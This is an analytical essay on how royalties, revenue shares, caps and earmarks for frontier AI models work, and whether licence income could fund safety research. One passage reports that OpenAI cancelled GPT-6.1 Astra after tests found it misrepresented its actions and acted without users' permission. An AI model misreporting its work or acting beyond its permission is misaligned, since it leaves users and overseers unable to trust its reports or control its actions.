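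A minimum payment is in effect a fixed fee paid in instalments. The licensee can't reduce it by giving the product away or switching to another model, but a start-up whose product has failed may be unable to pay it. With a cap, a licensee whose revenue passes $1.5 billion in a year owes no royalty on additional revenue, so the royalty no longer discourages further sales. But the cap also reduces income from the most successful licensees, from which a royalty gains most over a fixed fee.

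### What shrinks the royalty base

The revenue on which a licensee owes royalties can shrink even while its business grows. OpenAI's standard price for GPT-6 Astra is $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a task with 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs $2. The same task costs $1 in a batch and $4 in fast mode. If the customer buys through a cloud company, the reseller's fee also reduces the developer's income, as it does for Anthropic.

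Better models can reduce licence revenue by using fewer tokens per task. OpenAI says it trained Astra to complete tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. If a later model needed half the tokens at the same price per token, a task that had brought in $2 would bring in $1, though the customer would get the same result. A royalty on the customer's own sales wouldn't fall in this way, which is one reason a laboratory might prefer it.

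Competition reduces both kinds of royalty. A rival laboratory with a similar model can force down the price of tokens. If a licensee's competitor builds its product on a cheaper model and cuts its price from $30 to $20 a month, the licensee may have to match it. A royalty on the licensee's revenue then falls by a third per subscriber, even though the licensee hasn't changed models.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, limit how long a laboratory can charge for a given level of capability. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and 7 points, so the gap isn't obviously closing.

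Suppose a company signs a three-year licence for one fixed version of the best closed model. If open models lag by four months, the company could download an equally capable model for free during the last 32 months of the licence. It would still have to pay for computers to run the free model and staff to adapt it. It might also find the free model worse for the company's own work, since Epoch's index is an average over benchmarks. But to earn a large royalty in the third year, the laboratory would have to keep supplying newer models, so a clause covering successor models is worth little unless the laboratory stays ahead.

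A licensee can also use a model's answers to train a replacement, which is called *distillation*. At Astra's list price, a billion tokens of output cost $50,000, or $25,000 in a batch, plus the cost of the input. That many tokens might be enough to train a small model for one narrow task, such as sorting insurance claims. A licensee that would otherwise pay $1 million a year in royalties has a strong reason to try this.

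*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it is to police distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Developers rarely disclose in any standard way which other models supplied their training data or feedback. Copyright may not help, because it requires a human author and no settled precedent covers model weights or outputs. It is also unclear whether a distilled model counts as a derivative work. A contract can forbid distillation or require a royalty on the resulting model, and a licence for the Falcon models has a clause on models trained from outputs. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and enforcing it depends on someone detecting the distillation.

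Chae and colleagues also examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that 61.4 percent have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. These licences let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A developer that wanted a royalty on such a model would usually depend on users to identify themselves, since it can rarely monitor them.

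Many products combine several models, and the parties may be unable to agree on how much revenue to attribute to each. Suppose a coding tool brings in $100 million a year and uses models from three laboratories. One model handles the hardest 20 percent of requests, and half of the customers would leave without it. A 5 percent royalty on that model's share of revenue is $1 million if the share is based on requests and $2.5 million if it is based on the customers who would leave.

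Counting the customers a tool would lose without a model measures the model's value better than counting tokens does, but this method can't be used for every laboratory at once. If a tool uses models from three laboratories, and removing any one of them would drive away half the customers, the laboratories' claims add up to 150 percent of the tool's revenue. Shares based on tokens always add up to 100 percent, but they reward a laboratory whose model gives long answers.

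### Restricted and withdrawn models

The laboratory itself can reduce the royalty base by restricting its model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. On 3 September it released Astra to a limited number of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers to follow within days.

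OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme. Fast Company Middle East reported that the ordinary version refuses tasks such as exploit discovery.

A hypothetical licence shows how such decisions affect payments. A security company expects $10 million a month in sales of services built on a new model. It can pay a 10 percent royalty on those sales for the next 12 months or a fixed fee of $10 million at signing. Each row below adds one restriction to those in the rows above.

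| What happens | Royalty over 12 months | Fixed fee |
|---|---|---|
| Full release on the day of signing | $12.0m | $10m |
| The laboratory releases the model two months late | $10.0m | $10m |
| The model refuses tasks behind 40% of sales | $6.0m | $10m |
| The laboratory withdraws the model after month 8 | $3.6m | $10m |

With a royalty, the laboratory loses $8.4 million because of its own restrictions. With a fee, the licensee bears the whole loss unless the contract gives it a refund. Whether the prospect of losing royalties makes a laboratory less cautious is a separate question. The parties can prevent some of the loss from a delay by starting the 12-month period on the day of release.

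OpenAI warned that its safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action, but a task running through the API stops. If the security company pays a royalty on each finished report it sells, a stopped task produces no report and therefore no royalty. A price per token could still bring in money for the tokens used before the stop.

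It is hard to tell how much revenue OpenAI lost. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wanted to block these requests, so the increase doesn't measure lost sales to legitimate customers, and the announcement gives no estimate of those sales.

Some safeguards raise costs without reducing sales. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring of all work in which Astra uses tools for outside customers, at "significant compute cost". Suppose a licensee has sales of $10 million and costs of $7 million, and the laboratory then passes on $1 million in monitoring costs. A 10 percent profit share would fall from $300,000 to $200,000, while a 3 percent revenue royalty would stay at $300,000.

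A developer that refuses a use may later sell it as a separate product. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised security research, to a small group of vetted customers, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. So OpenAI had only postponed some of the revenue from security research. But GPT-6 Cyber has far fewer customers than the ordinary model, and OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources.

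Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's October release after internal tests found that it misrepresented its actions more often and acted without users' permission. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model for further training. A royalty on products built with GPT-6.1 Astra would have paid nothing, whereas a laboratory that had sold access in advance for a non-refundable fee would have kept the money.

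A company that has seen a laboratory cancel a model will probably want a refund clause before it pays in advance for the next one, or it will offer part of the fee only on release. The laboratory loses that milestone payment if it holds the model back. The licensee may also build its product on a rival's model while it waits. By the time the laboratory releases its own, the licensee will be more familiar with the rival's model, and the laboratory may have to charge less to win the licensee back.

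## What licences and revenue shares on AI models have paid

AI developers and their partners have tried several of these forms of payment, from a plain royalty to a capped revenue share. Their experience shows whether companies can agree on a contingent payment, measure what they owe and keep to the terms, but not whether a fixed fee for the same model would have raised more.

| Who pays whom | Royalty base | Rate | Cap and duration | Outcome |
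|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial users of Falcon pay TII | Revenue attributable to the model | 10% above $1m a year | No cap or end date | TII waived it for the largest model within the month |
| Microsoft pays OpenAI | Not stated by OpenAI | Not stated by OpenAI | Ended April 2026 | Microsoft keeps its licence without the payments |
| OpenAI pays Microsoft | OpenAI's revenue | 20% (press report) | $38bn in total (press report), through 2030 | Continues |
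| Customers pay Anthropic | Tokens used | A price per token | Many large customers have no long-term contract | About $3.8bn in 2025 |
| Anthropic pays cloud companies | Sales made through their clouds | About 16 cents per dollar in 2025, about 35 in early 2026 | Continues | At least $2.7bn in the first half of 2026 |

In the third and fifth rows, the developer pays. Those payments show that large companies can operate a revenue share, but also reduce the developer's income.

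### Falcon's 10 percent royalty

In May 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute in Abu Dhabi, offered a family of open-weight language models called Falcon under its own licence. Non-commercial use was free. A firm that expected to earn revenue from a Falcon model had to apply for permission, and the default royalty was 10 percent of revenue attributable to the model above $1 million a year (TII 2023). A firm earning $3 million a year from a model would owe $200,000, or 6.7 percent of that revenue.

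The licence covers distillation by defining derivative works to include any model trained on the outputs of Falcon or of another derivative. If one firm adapted Falcon and a second firm trained a new model on the adapted version's answers, the second firm would need TII's permission to earn money from its model and would owe the royalty too. TII could enforce these terms only if it found out where the training data came from.

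Other terms are easier to avoid. The licence covers six named models and no later versions. A firm needs permission only if it expects revenue "directly attributable" to the model, although the royalty then covers indirect revenue too. A bank that used Falcon to answer complaints could argue that it earned nothing directly from the model and so owed no royalty. Firms that pay report their own revenue once a year, and the licence gives TII no right to audit them. TII also disclaims nearly all liability, so it would have shared in a licensee's sales but not in any losses caused by a defect.

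On 31 May 2023, TII dropped the royalty on Falcon 40B, the largest of the six, and moved it to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The announcement, *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023), attributes the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI". It also mentions simpler licence management, faster project starts and the United Arab Emirates' position as a leader in AI. An institute that wants to promote its country's position in AI probably gains more from wide use of its model than from licence income, especially when users can choose rivals such as Meta's LLaMA.

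Under the standard terms, a firm's first accounts were due a year after it received permission. TII dated the licence May 2023, so no royalty on Falcon 40B could have come due before the waiver. The case shows how quickly a licensor may give up a royalty, but not whether licensees would have reported their revenue honestly.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Until April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI each paid the other a share of revenue. Microsoft's payments were closer to a licence royalty, because Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's models and sells access to them. OpenAI's payments go to Microsoft, which has supplied OpenAI with capital and computing power.

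OpenAI (2026) announced new terms on 27 April in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a revenue share through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap. The announcement gives neither the percentage nor the cap. CNBC reported a rate of 20 percent from an unnamed source, and Quartz repeated it. One person told The Information that the cap is $38 billion, but Reuters couldn't immediately verify this, according to Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*.

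Microsoft's payments ended as part of a larger trade, in which OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud company, including Amazon and Google. Before the amendment, Microsoft had reportedly considered suing Amazon and OpenAI over a $50 billion cloud agreement that it thought might breach its exclusive rights. OpenAI may have given up the royalty to reach customers on other clouds, so we can't infer that either side considered the royalty too high or too low.

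The amendment also made OpenAI's payments independent of its technological progress. Earlier terms linked them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. The October 2025 version required an independent panel to verify that OpenAI had reached AGI before certain terms changed, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*.

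So the companies kept a payment based on revenue, which accountants already check, and dropped a condition based on a concept experts can't agree how to define. A contract that tied payments to a model's safety would face a similar difficulty, because the two sides would need to agree on a test before a large sum depended on the result.

Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI's revenue share has paid Microsoft. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). That figure includes the revenue share, but Microsoft doesn't report the share separately. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, equal to about three months of Microsoft's revenue from these arrangements.

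### What the cap does to the payment

At a rate of 20 percent, OpenAI reaches a $38 billion cap after earning $190 billion in qualifying revenue. According to an estimate in Business Chief, the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. This implies that OpenAI would have paid $135 billion without a cap, on total revenue of $675 billion.

| OpenAI's total revenue in the period | Owed without a cap | Owed with the cap | Share of revenue actually paid |
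|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $20bn | $20bn | 20% |
| $190bn | $38bn | $38bn | 20% |
| $400bn | $80bn | $38bn | 9.5% |
| $675bn | $135bn | $38bn | 5.6% |

Microsoft still bears the whole loss if OpenAI sells less than expected, but it earns nothing on OpenAI's revenue above $190 billion, where a royalty would have had the greatest advantage over a fixed fee.

The new terms turn an open-ended expense into a fixed and predictable one, as Business Chief describes them, only if OpenAI is certain to pass $190 billion in sales before the end of 2030. In that case, an extra sale today brings part of the payment forward without raising the total, so the revenue share works like a $38 billion debt that OpenAI repays faster when sales are good. If OpenAI might fall short, each extra dollar of sales can still add 20 cents to what it owes.

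Unlike an ordinary licensor, Microsoft had a reason to accept a cap on its revenue share, because it owns about 27 percent of OpenAI. If each dollar OpenAI keeps adds a dollar to the company's value, Microsoft recovers about 27 cents of it as a shareholder. On paper, its stake was worth approximately $135 billion in October 2025, about three and a half times the most that the capped revenue share can pay. But Microsoft got those shares by investing more than $13 billion, and a laboratory licensing its model to a drug company wouldn't normally make such an investment.

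### OpenAI's proposal to share in discoveries

Friar had suggested that OpenAI could take a stake in drugs discovered with its technology. On 3 February 2026, Sam Altman was more specific, saying that OpenAI could cover a drug company's cost of using its models and "get some royalty" from the resulting discoveries (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery*, 2026). He said OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time, so there was no payment record.

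Suppose OpenAI gives a programme $10 million worth of computing, and the programme has a 5 percent chance of producing a drug that sells $1 billion a year for ten years. Expected sales are $500 million in total, so a 2 percent royalty would recover the $10 million on average. But if sales begin only after ten years and OpenAI wants a return of 10 percent a year, those expected sales are worth about $118 million today, and OpenAI needs a royalty of about 8.4 percent, roughly four times as high, just to earn that return.

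A drug company might accept a rate like that from a partner that does much of the discovery work. AstraZeneca's deal with insitro, for example, includes a single-digit royalty. The $40 million upfront payment is less than 3 percent of the $1.5 billion that the deal could pay before royalties, so almost all the announced value depends on drugs that may fail. Insitro would keep the $40 million even if it reached none of its milestones. Under a pure royalty, OpenAI would get nothing from a failed programme and would already have paid for the computing.

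Albergotti compares OpenAI's offer to giving the novelist Stephen King free word-processing software in return for part of his next book's royalties. Drug companies do pay royalties for AI-assisted discovery, as the insitro deal shows, so his objection is about what a general-purpose model adds. He sees no improvement in final approvals, but writes that drug candidates designed with AI generally do better than others in phase 1 trials, which test safety.

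If he is right, a royalty on drug sales pays the model's owner for the part of the process the model hasn't improved. Suppose five of ten ordinary candidates pass phase 1, eight of ten AI-designed candidates do, and one from each group wins approval. With the AI-designed candidates, the drug company gets no more drugs and pays for three more failures in later trials, which cost more. The model could still be valuable if it finds candidates faster or with fewer chemists. A charge for use would suit those savings better than a share of sales, because the company saves the money whether or not the drug reaches the market.

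### What Anthropic's customers pay

The ordinary price per token has by far the largest public record of any contingent payment on a frontier model. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. These figures come from the registration statement it filed on 26 October, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). An amended filing a week later added $16.96 billion for the third quarter (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*).

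About $3.8 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or 83 percent, came from customers who paid according to use. The other $789 million came from subscriptions. Reuters saw these figures in a confidential draft of the filing, and its report appears in Business Standard as *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic expects usage to provide "the substantial majority" of its revenue for the foreseeable future.

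Because Anthropic charges by use, its income has grown with its customers' use. In the amended filing, it reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means existing customers now spend roughly nine times as much as they did a year earlier. With a fixed annual fee based on earlier use, Anthropic would have missed most of that increase until it could raise the fee at renewal. It needed more computing power to earn the extra revenue, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

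The same flexibility lets customers leave. Two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, about $1.1 billion together, and Anthropic warns that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract. But it has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. If usage fell sharply, income would drop at once while these payments continued, and managers would have to look for savings elsewhere, possibly in safety research.

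Amazon's case suggests that a royalty on use can lead a large customer to look for other models. Gizmodo, citing The Information, reports that Amazon will pay Anthropic by the token from 2027, under a contract the two companies renegotiated in 2026. Amazon reportedly expects much higher bills and is looking for alternatives to Claude, which powers its coding agent Kiro, its workplace assistant Quick and a shopping assistant. If Amazon moves some of that work to other models, Anthropic will earn less from the higher price per use than it would at current usage, much as the royalty on contract reviews reduced the number of reviews sold.

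### What the cloud companies keep

Cloud companies handled 32 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2024, 47 percent in 2025 and 48 percent in the first half of 2026. Their fees grew much faster than those sales.

| Period | Sales through clouds | Fees | Fee per dollar of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $124m | $1.3m | 1 cent |
| 2025 | $2.16bn | $351m | 16 cents |
| First half of 2026 | $7.8bn | $2.7bn to $2.8bn | About 35 cents |

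The 2024 fee comes from The Information's analysis of company forecasts, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* summarises, and the 2025 fee is a Reuters calculation. The 2026 figure is based on the $2.7 billion increase in channel fees compared with the first half of 2025. Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs in that earlier period totalled only $120 million, so the 2026 fees must have been between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion. The 35 cents is probably a little too high for the cloud providers alone, because Anthropic's channel partners may include other companies.

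In its filing, Anthropic attributes the rise to "the growth of our business" (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*). Growth in sales explains less than half of the rise, and a higher fee on each dollar of sales explains the rest. At the 2025 rate of 16 cents per dollar of sales, sales of $7.8 billion would have produced fees of about $1.3 billion.

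A profit share would explain the higher rate. When Amazon sells Claude, Anthropic pays it for computing and then gives it half of the remaining gross profit, according to reporting by The Information quoted in Parekh's *AI: Amazon-Anthropic relationship evolving*. This fee rises when the model gets cheaper to run, even if its price doesn't change. Across all its sales, Anthropic kept 12 percent of its revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2025 and 85 percent a year later, as calculated in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Half of that is 6 cents per dollar of revenue in the first period and about 42 cents in the second.

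The actual fees roughly fit this. The average for all of 2025 lies between 6 and 42 cents, as expected if margins improved during the year, and a fee of 1 cent in 2024 would fit a business that earned almost nothing after serving costs. The 35 cents in 2026 is below 42, perhaps because Google and Microsoft take less than Amazon or because cloud customers cost more to serve. This is still an inference from press reports and company-wide margins. A change in the mix of partners could explain part of the rise, since Anthropic signed its cloud deal with Microsoft only in November 2025.

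If Amazon does take half the gross profit, it is well placed to check the amount. It bills the customers and sells Anthropic computing power, so it can see the revenue and much of the cost. A laboratory with a profit share in a drug would need an audit to see either.

Under the profit share, Anthropic and Amazon also share the risk of a price war. Suppose a $100 sale costs $15 to serve, so that each company keeps $42.50. If competition cuts the price to $80, each keeps $32.50. With a flat fee of 16 percent of revenue, Anthropic would keep $69 before the cut and $52.20 after it. It would bear $16.80 of the $20 loss but still earn more than under the profit share. Anthropic therefore gives up a lot of money when margins are high in exchange for paying little when they are low, as they were in 2024.

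The accounting method also changes the royalty base. Because Anthropic sets the price and delivers the service, it counts the customer's full payment as revenue and records the cloud company's fee as a cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Reserving 1 percent of revenue from cloud sales would have raised $78 million in the first half of 2026 under Anthropic's method, but about $51 million if the cloud companies' fees were deducted first.

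### Which deals become public

Contingent payments have worked at large scale where one company measures usage or collects the money itself. Anthropic counts the tokens, and the cloud companies bill the customers. TII's royalty relied on licensees to report their own revenue, and it ended before the first report was due. One abandoned licence can't show that self-reporting fails, but the best evidence for contingent payments therefore comes from the cases that are easiest to measure.

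The public cases are also unusually successful. Anthropic published its accounts because it wanted to sell shares after its revenue had grown about fourteenfold in a year. A developer whose metered revenue had collapsed would be less likely to try to go public, so its figures might never be published. Microsoft's income from OpenAI is large enough to matter to its shareholders, whereas two private companies can keep a small royalty confidential.

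Failed negotiations leave even less evidence, because there is no contract to count when a drug company refuses to give a laboratory a share of its sales. Press reports of successful drug deals usually give the largest sum the deal could pay, while a missed milestone may get no attention. A list of announced deals therefore overstates both how often companies accept royalties and how much the royalties bring in.

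The rates in these deals are poor guides to what an unconnected licensee would pay for a model alone, because several of the companies have other dealings with each other. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's investors, suppliers, distributors and competitors, and Microsoft has a similar mix of roles with OpenAI. Amazon might accept a lower fee on Claude sales to win a larger computing contract, or charge a higher one because Anthropic depends on its data centres.

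These companies have also changed their terms often. TII dropped its royalty within a month, Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote theirs in April 2026, and Anthropic and Amazon agreed on a new way of charging for Amazon's own use. A safety research group that hired staff because it expected ten years of royalties would risk the two companies renegotiating without it. None of the parties designed these payments to fund safety work, and no such group had a right to any of the money or a say when the terms changed.

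## Binding licence revenue to safety work

A laboratory can promise part of its licence revenue to safety researchers and then spend less on safety from its other funds. Total safety spending may therefore rise by much less than the promised amount, or not at all.

### When an earmark replaces other spending

Suppose a laboratory plans to spend 150 on safety next year from general funds. It then signs licences that reserve 100 for safety work. Its managers see that the safety teams now have plenty of money, so they cut the contribution from general funds by 60, to 90. Total safety spending is 90 + 100 = 190. The laboratory can truthfully report that licences paid for 100 of safety work, but the licences raised safety spending by only 40. The 60 cut from the general contribution can go to training runs or marketing.

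A laboratory that cared only about the total would go further. If it thought 150 was the right amount, it would cut the ordinary budget by the full 100 and still spend 150. Its spending would rise only if the earmark were larger than the amount it already wanted to spend. With a planned budget of 80, for example, the ordinary budget would fall to zero and the total would rise by 20. Real managers may cut less, particularly if the earmarked money can't buy the same things, as when it can pay for outside audits but not for the salaries of an internal team.

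A small earmark at a large laboratory might therefore add no safety work. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which at most about $2.4 billion went on serving customers. It estimated that safety work used 6 percent of its research computing in one week in July. At that share of the remaining $6.5 billion, safety work would have cost about $390 million before salaries. Anthropic could have met an earmark of 1 percent of revenue, or $163 million, by relabelling less than half of its existing safety computing. One week may be unrepresentative, but the conclusion holds unless the estimate is more than double the true share for the half-year.

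A contract can limit displacement by setting a minimum for the ordinary budget. The US Food and Drug Administration is under a similar rule. It may collect fees from drug companies for reviewing their products only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding above the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation.

A floor based on an old budget does little in a fast-growing laboratory. If the safety budget would have grown from 150 to 600 next year anyway, a floor of 150 lets the laboratory spend 500 from general funds and 100 from the earmark, which complies fully but adds nothing to safety spending. A floor set as a percentage of research spending would keep up with growth, but it would also give managers a reason to call more of their research "safety".

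### Who controls the money

Besides displacement, an earmark can fail because the event that triggers payment never happens, or because the people who control the money prefer to spend it on something else.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Size | Who has discretion | Recipient | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence clause paying a safety body | The licensee's sales | A rate in the contract | Licensor and licensee, if they can amend it | The named body | The body, if the contract lets it sue |
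| Windfall Clause (a proposal) | Profit above a set share of world output | Rises with profit | Depends on the terms the company signs | Causes that benefit humanity broadly | Depends on the terms the company signs |
| OpenAI's 2023 computing pledge | None beyond the announcement | 20% of the computing power secured by then | OpenAI's managers | OpenAI's own researchers | Apparently nobody outside OpenAI |
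| OpenAI Foundation's shares | OpenAI's share value | 26% plus a warrant | The Foundation's board | Health, AI resilience and other causes | The Foundation as owner, and charity regulators |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's share value | 5%, possibly more later | Anthropic | Possibly nonprofits or groups of people | Stockholders at most |
| Permit auctions, chip taxes and fees | Training, buying chips or applying for approval | Set by auction or law | The legislature | A government or regulator | The state |

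### A clause that pays a third party

The 3 percent royalty in the hypothetical drug deal brought the laboratory $60 million a year. The contract could instead send 2.7 percent to the laboratory and 0.3 percent, or $6 million, directly to an independent safety institute. The laboratory would never hold the institute's share, so it couldn't divert the money in a bad year. English and American law both let the parties give the institute the right to sue for unpaid amounts, even though it didn't sign the contract.

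This protects the institute against non-payment but not against renegotiation. Microsoft paid Spyglass $7.5 million in cash, plus some software, to end its royalties. An institute with a tenth of those royalties could have lost its income at once. To protect itself, it would have needed a right to veto changes or to receive a tenth of any buyout. A tenth of the cash in that buyout was $750,000.

The licensee probably cares about the total rate, not who receives the money. It has little reason to pay 3.3 percent just because part of the money goes to safety, so the $6 million would come out of the laboratory's share. The laboratory could respond by cutting its own safety budget. Even then, the clause would move some safety work to people the laboratory doesn't employ, which might be worthwhile if outsiders are more willing to publish bad news.

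### Promises of profit and computing power

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them. The profit thresholds are set as shares of world output. The clause is meant to spread the benefits of AI widely, so safety work would receive money only if the people distributing the donations chose to fund it.

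Suppose world output is $120 trillion, and a clause takes nothing from profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent of profits in the next band.

| Annual profit | Share of world output | Owed under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| $100bn | 0.08% | Nothing |
| $200bn | 0.17% | $0.8bn |
| $2,000bn | 1.67% | $171bn |

A company might sign because the promise costs it little today and applies only to a fortune it will probably never make. For the same reason, the clause is unlikely to pay for any safety work in the next few years. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so even a clause with no threshold would have raised nothing from it. That loss was five times its revenue, so it probably consists mostly of accounting charges rather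 than cash spent. An earmark based on profit would have to specify which charges count, a dispute that one based on revenue would avoid.

OpenAI's July 2023 computing pledge was supposed to take effect at once, through a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, which dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised amount of computing power.

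OpenAI's 20 percent pledge applied only to computing power it had already secured, so the team's share would have shrunk as the company grew, even if OpenAI had kept the pledge. Suppose the company had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubled this every year. The pledge would cover 20 units. Spread evenly over the promised four years, that is 5 units a year, which falls from 5 percent of the company's computing power in the first year to 0.6 percent in the fourth. If the team could use all 20 units every year, its share would still fall from 20 to 2.5 percent. OpenAI didn't publish a schedule that would have let outsiders check whether it was keeping the pledge under either reading.

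Bengio and colleagues call for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety, which avoids this problem because the amount grows with the budget. A third of Anthropic's $6.5 billion of non-serving computing would be about $2.2 billion for the half-year, more than five times the estimated $390 million. Existing safety spending is too small for a commitment that large simply to replace it. But nobody can enforce the commitment, and a company that adopted it would be under great pressure to classify ordinary research as safety work.

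### Shares in the company

A shareholding is also a contingent payment. Its value depends on what investors expect the whole company to earn, so it can rise long before the company makes a profit. To spend that value, the owner has to sell shares, borrow against them or wait for dividends.

#### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, the Foundation received 26 percent of its shares, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which OpenAI said would give it significant additional equity if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant therefore pays a lot, but only in an extreme outcome, much like the call options in the auction examples.

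The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" but has set no time frame, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion that year, less than 1 percent of the value of its stake in OpenAI. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), the resilience programme covers model safety, protections for young users and preparation for biological threats, including natural ones. The March plans also included life sciences, jobs and community programmes, but left the details of specific grants for later.

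Its earlier safety grants were small. In 2024 the Foundation gave away about $7.6 million. Observer lists two safety grants in that total, $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling very capable AI, which together made up about a quarter of the year's giving. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) describes $50 million, announced in October 2026, for 163 nonprofits working in community services, the arts and local journalism. That is about 25 times as much as the two safety grants. The Foundation had far less money to give in 2024, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it shows that a large stake in an AI company can fund much besides safety.

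#### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in *Investing in the public benefit* on 18 October 2026. The company would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline.

Anthropic names large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as possible uses of the Fund, with workers affected by AI as the main example. It lists safety research among the activities it keeps inside the company, because they have "both a public benefit component and for-profit value", and does not name safety work as a use of the Fund. A donation to a safety nonprofit would fit the Fund's description, but the announced terms do not reserve money for one.

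The phrase about for-profit value also matters for displacement. If safety research helps to sell Claude, Anthropic would pay for some of it without any earmark. Outside money is most likely to fund work that would not otherwise happen if that work has no commercial value, such as checking a competitor's model or publishing a method that helps everyone.

The announcement left the baseline open. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, puts it at the $83 price at which Anthropic first sold shares to the public, so the first increase could come at $124.50. The Fund's 5 percent is nearly 850 million shares. Ignoring any new shares the company issues, the additional 2 percent would have a large effect:

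| Share price | Stake | Value of the Fund |
|---|---|---|
| $83 | 5% | $71bn |
| $124.50, board adds nothing | 5% | $106bn |
| $124.50, board adds 2% | 7% | $148bn |

The Fund would more than double in value when the company's value rose by half, a steeper increase than any fixed share of revenue or profit would give. But the step from $106 billion to $148 billion depends on a board vote. The terms are also ambiguous at higher prices. A fivefold rise allows eight steps and a stake of 21 percent if each step is 50 percent of the original $83, but only three steps and a stake of 11 percent if each step is 50 percent above the last. In October, Business Today noted that Anthropic had not disclosed how it would calculate the milestones, whether the stake had a ceiling or when the Fund would pay out.

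It is also unclear whether the Fund has received its first shares. UA.News reports that it has, but *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story carried by WFTV after the share sale, still describes the 5 percent as a plan. Neither report confirms that stockholders approved the plan. Approval shouldn't be difficult, because a special share gives Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters.

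The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, so it doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns, as a private foundation would. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express (*From Carnegie to Claude*) that with Anthropic's structure, "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary." Anthropic has said it will report on the Fund's activities, but the Fund wouldn't have to file the kind of tax data that let outsiders learn about the OpenAI nonprofit's two safety grants in 2024.

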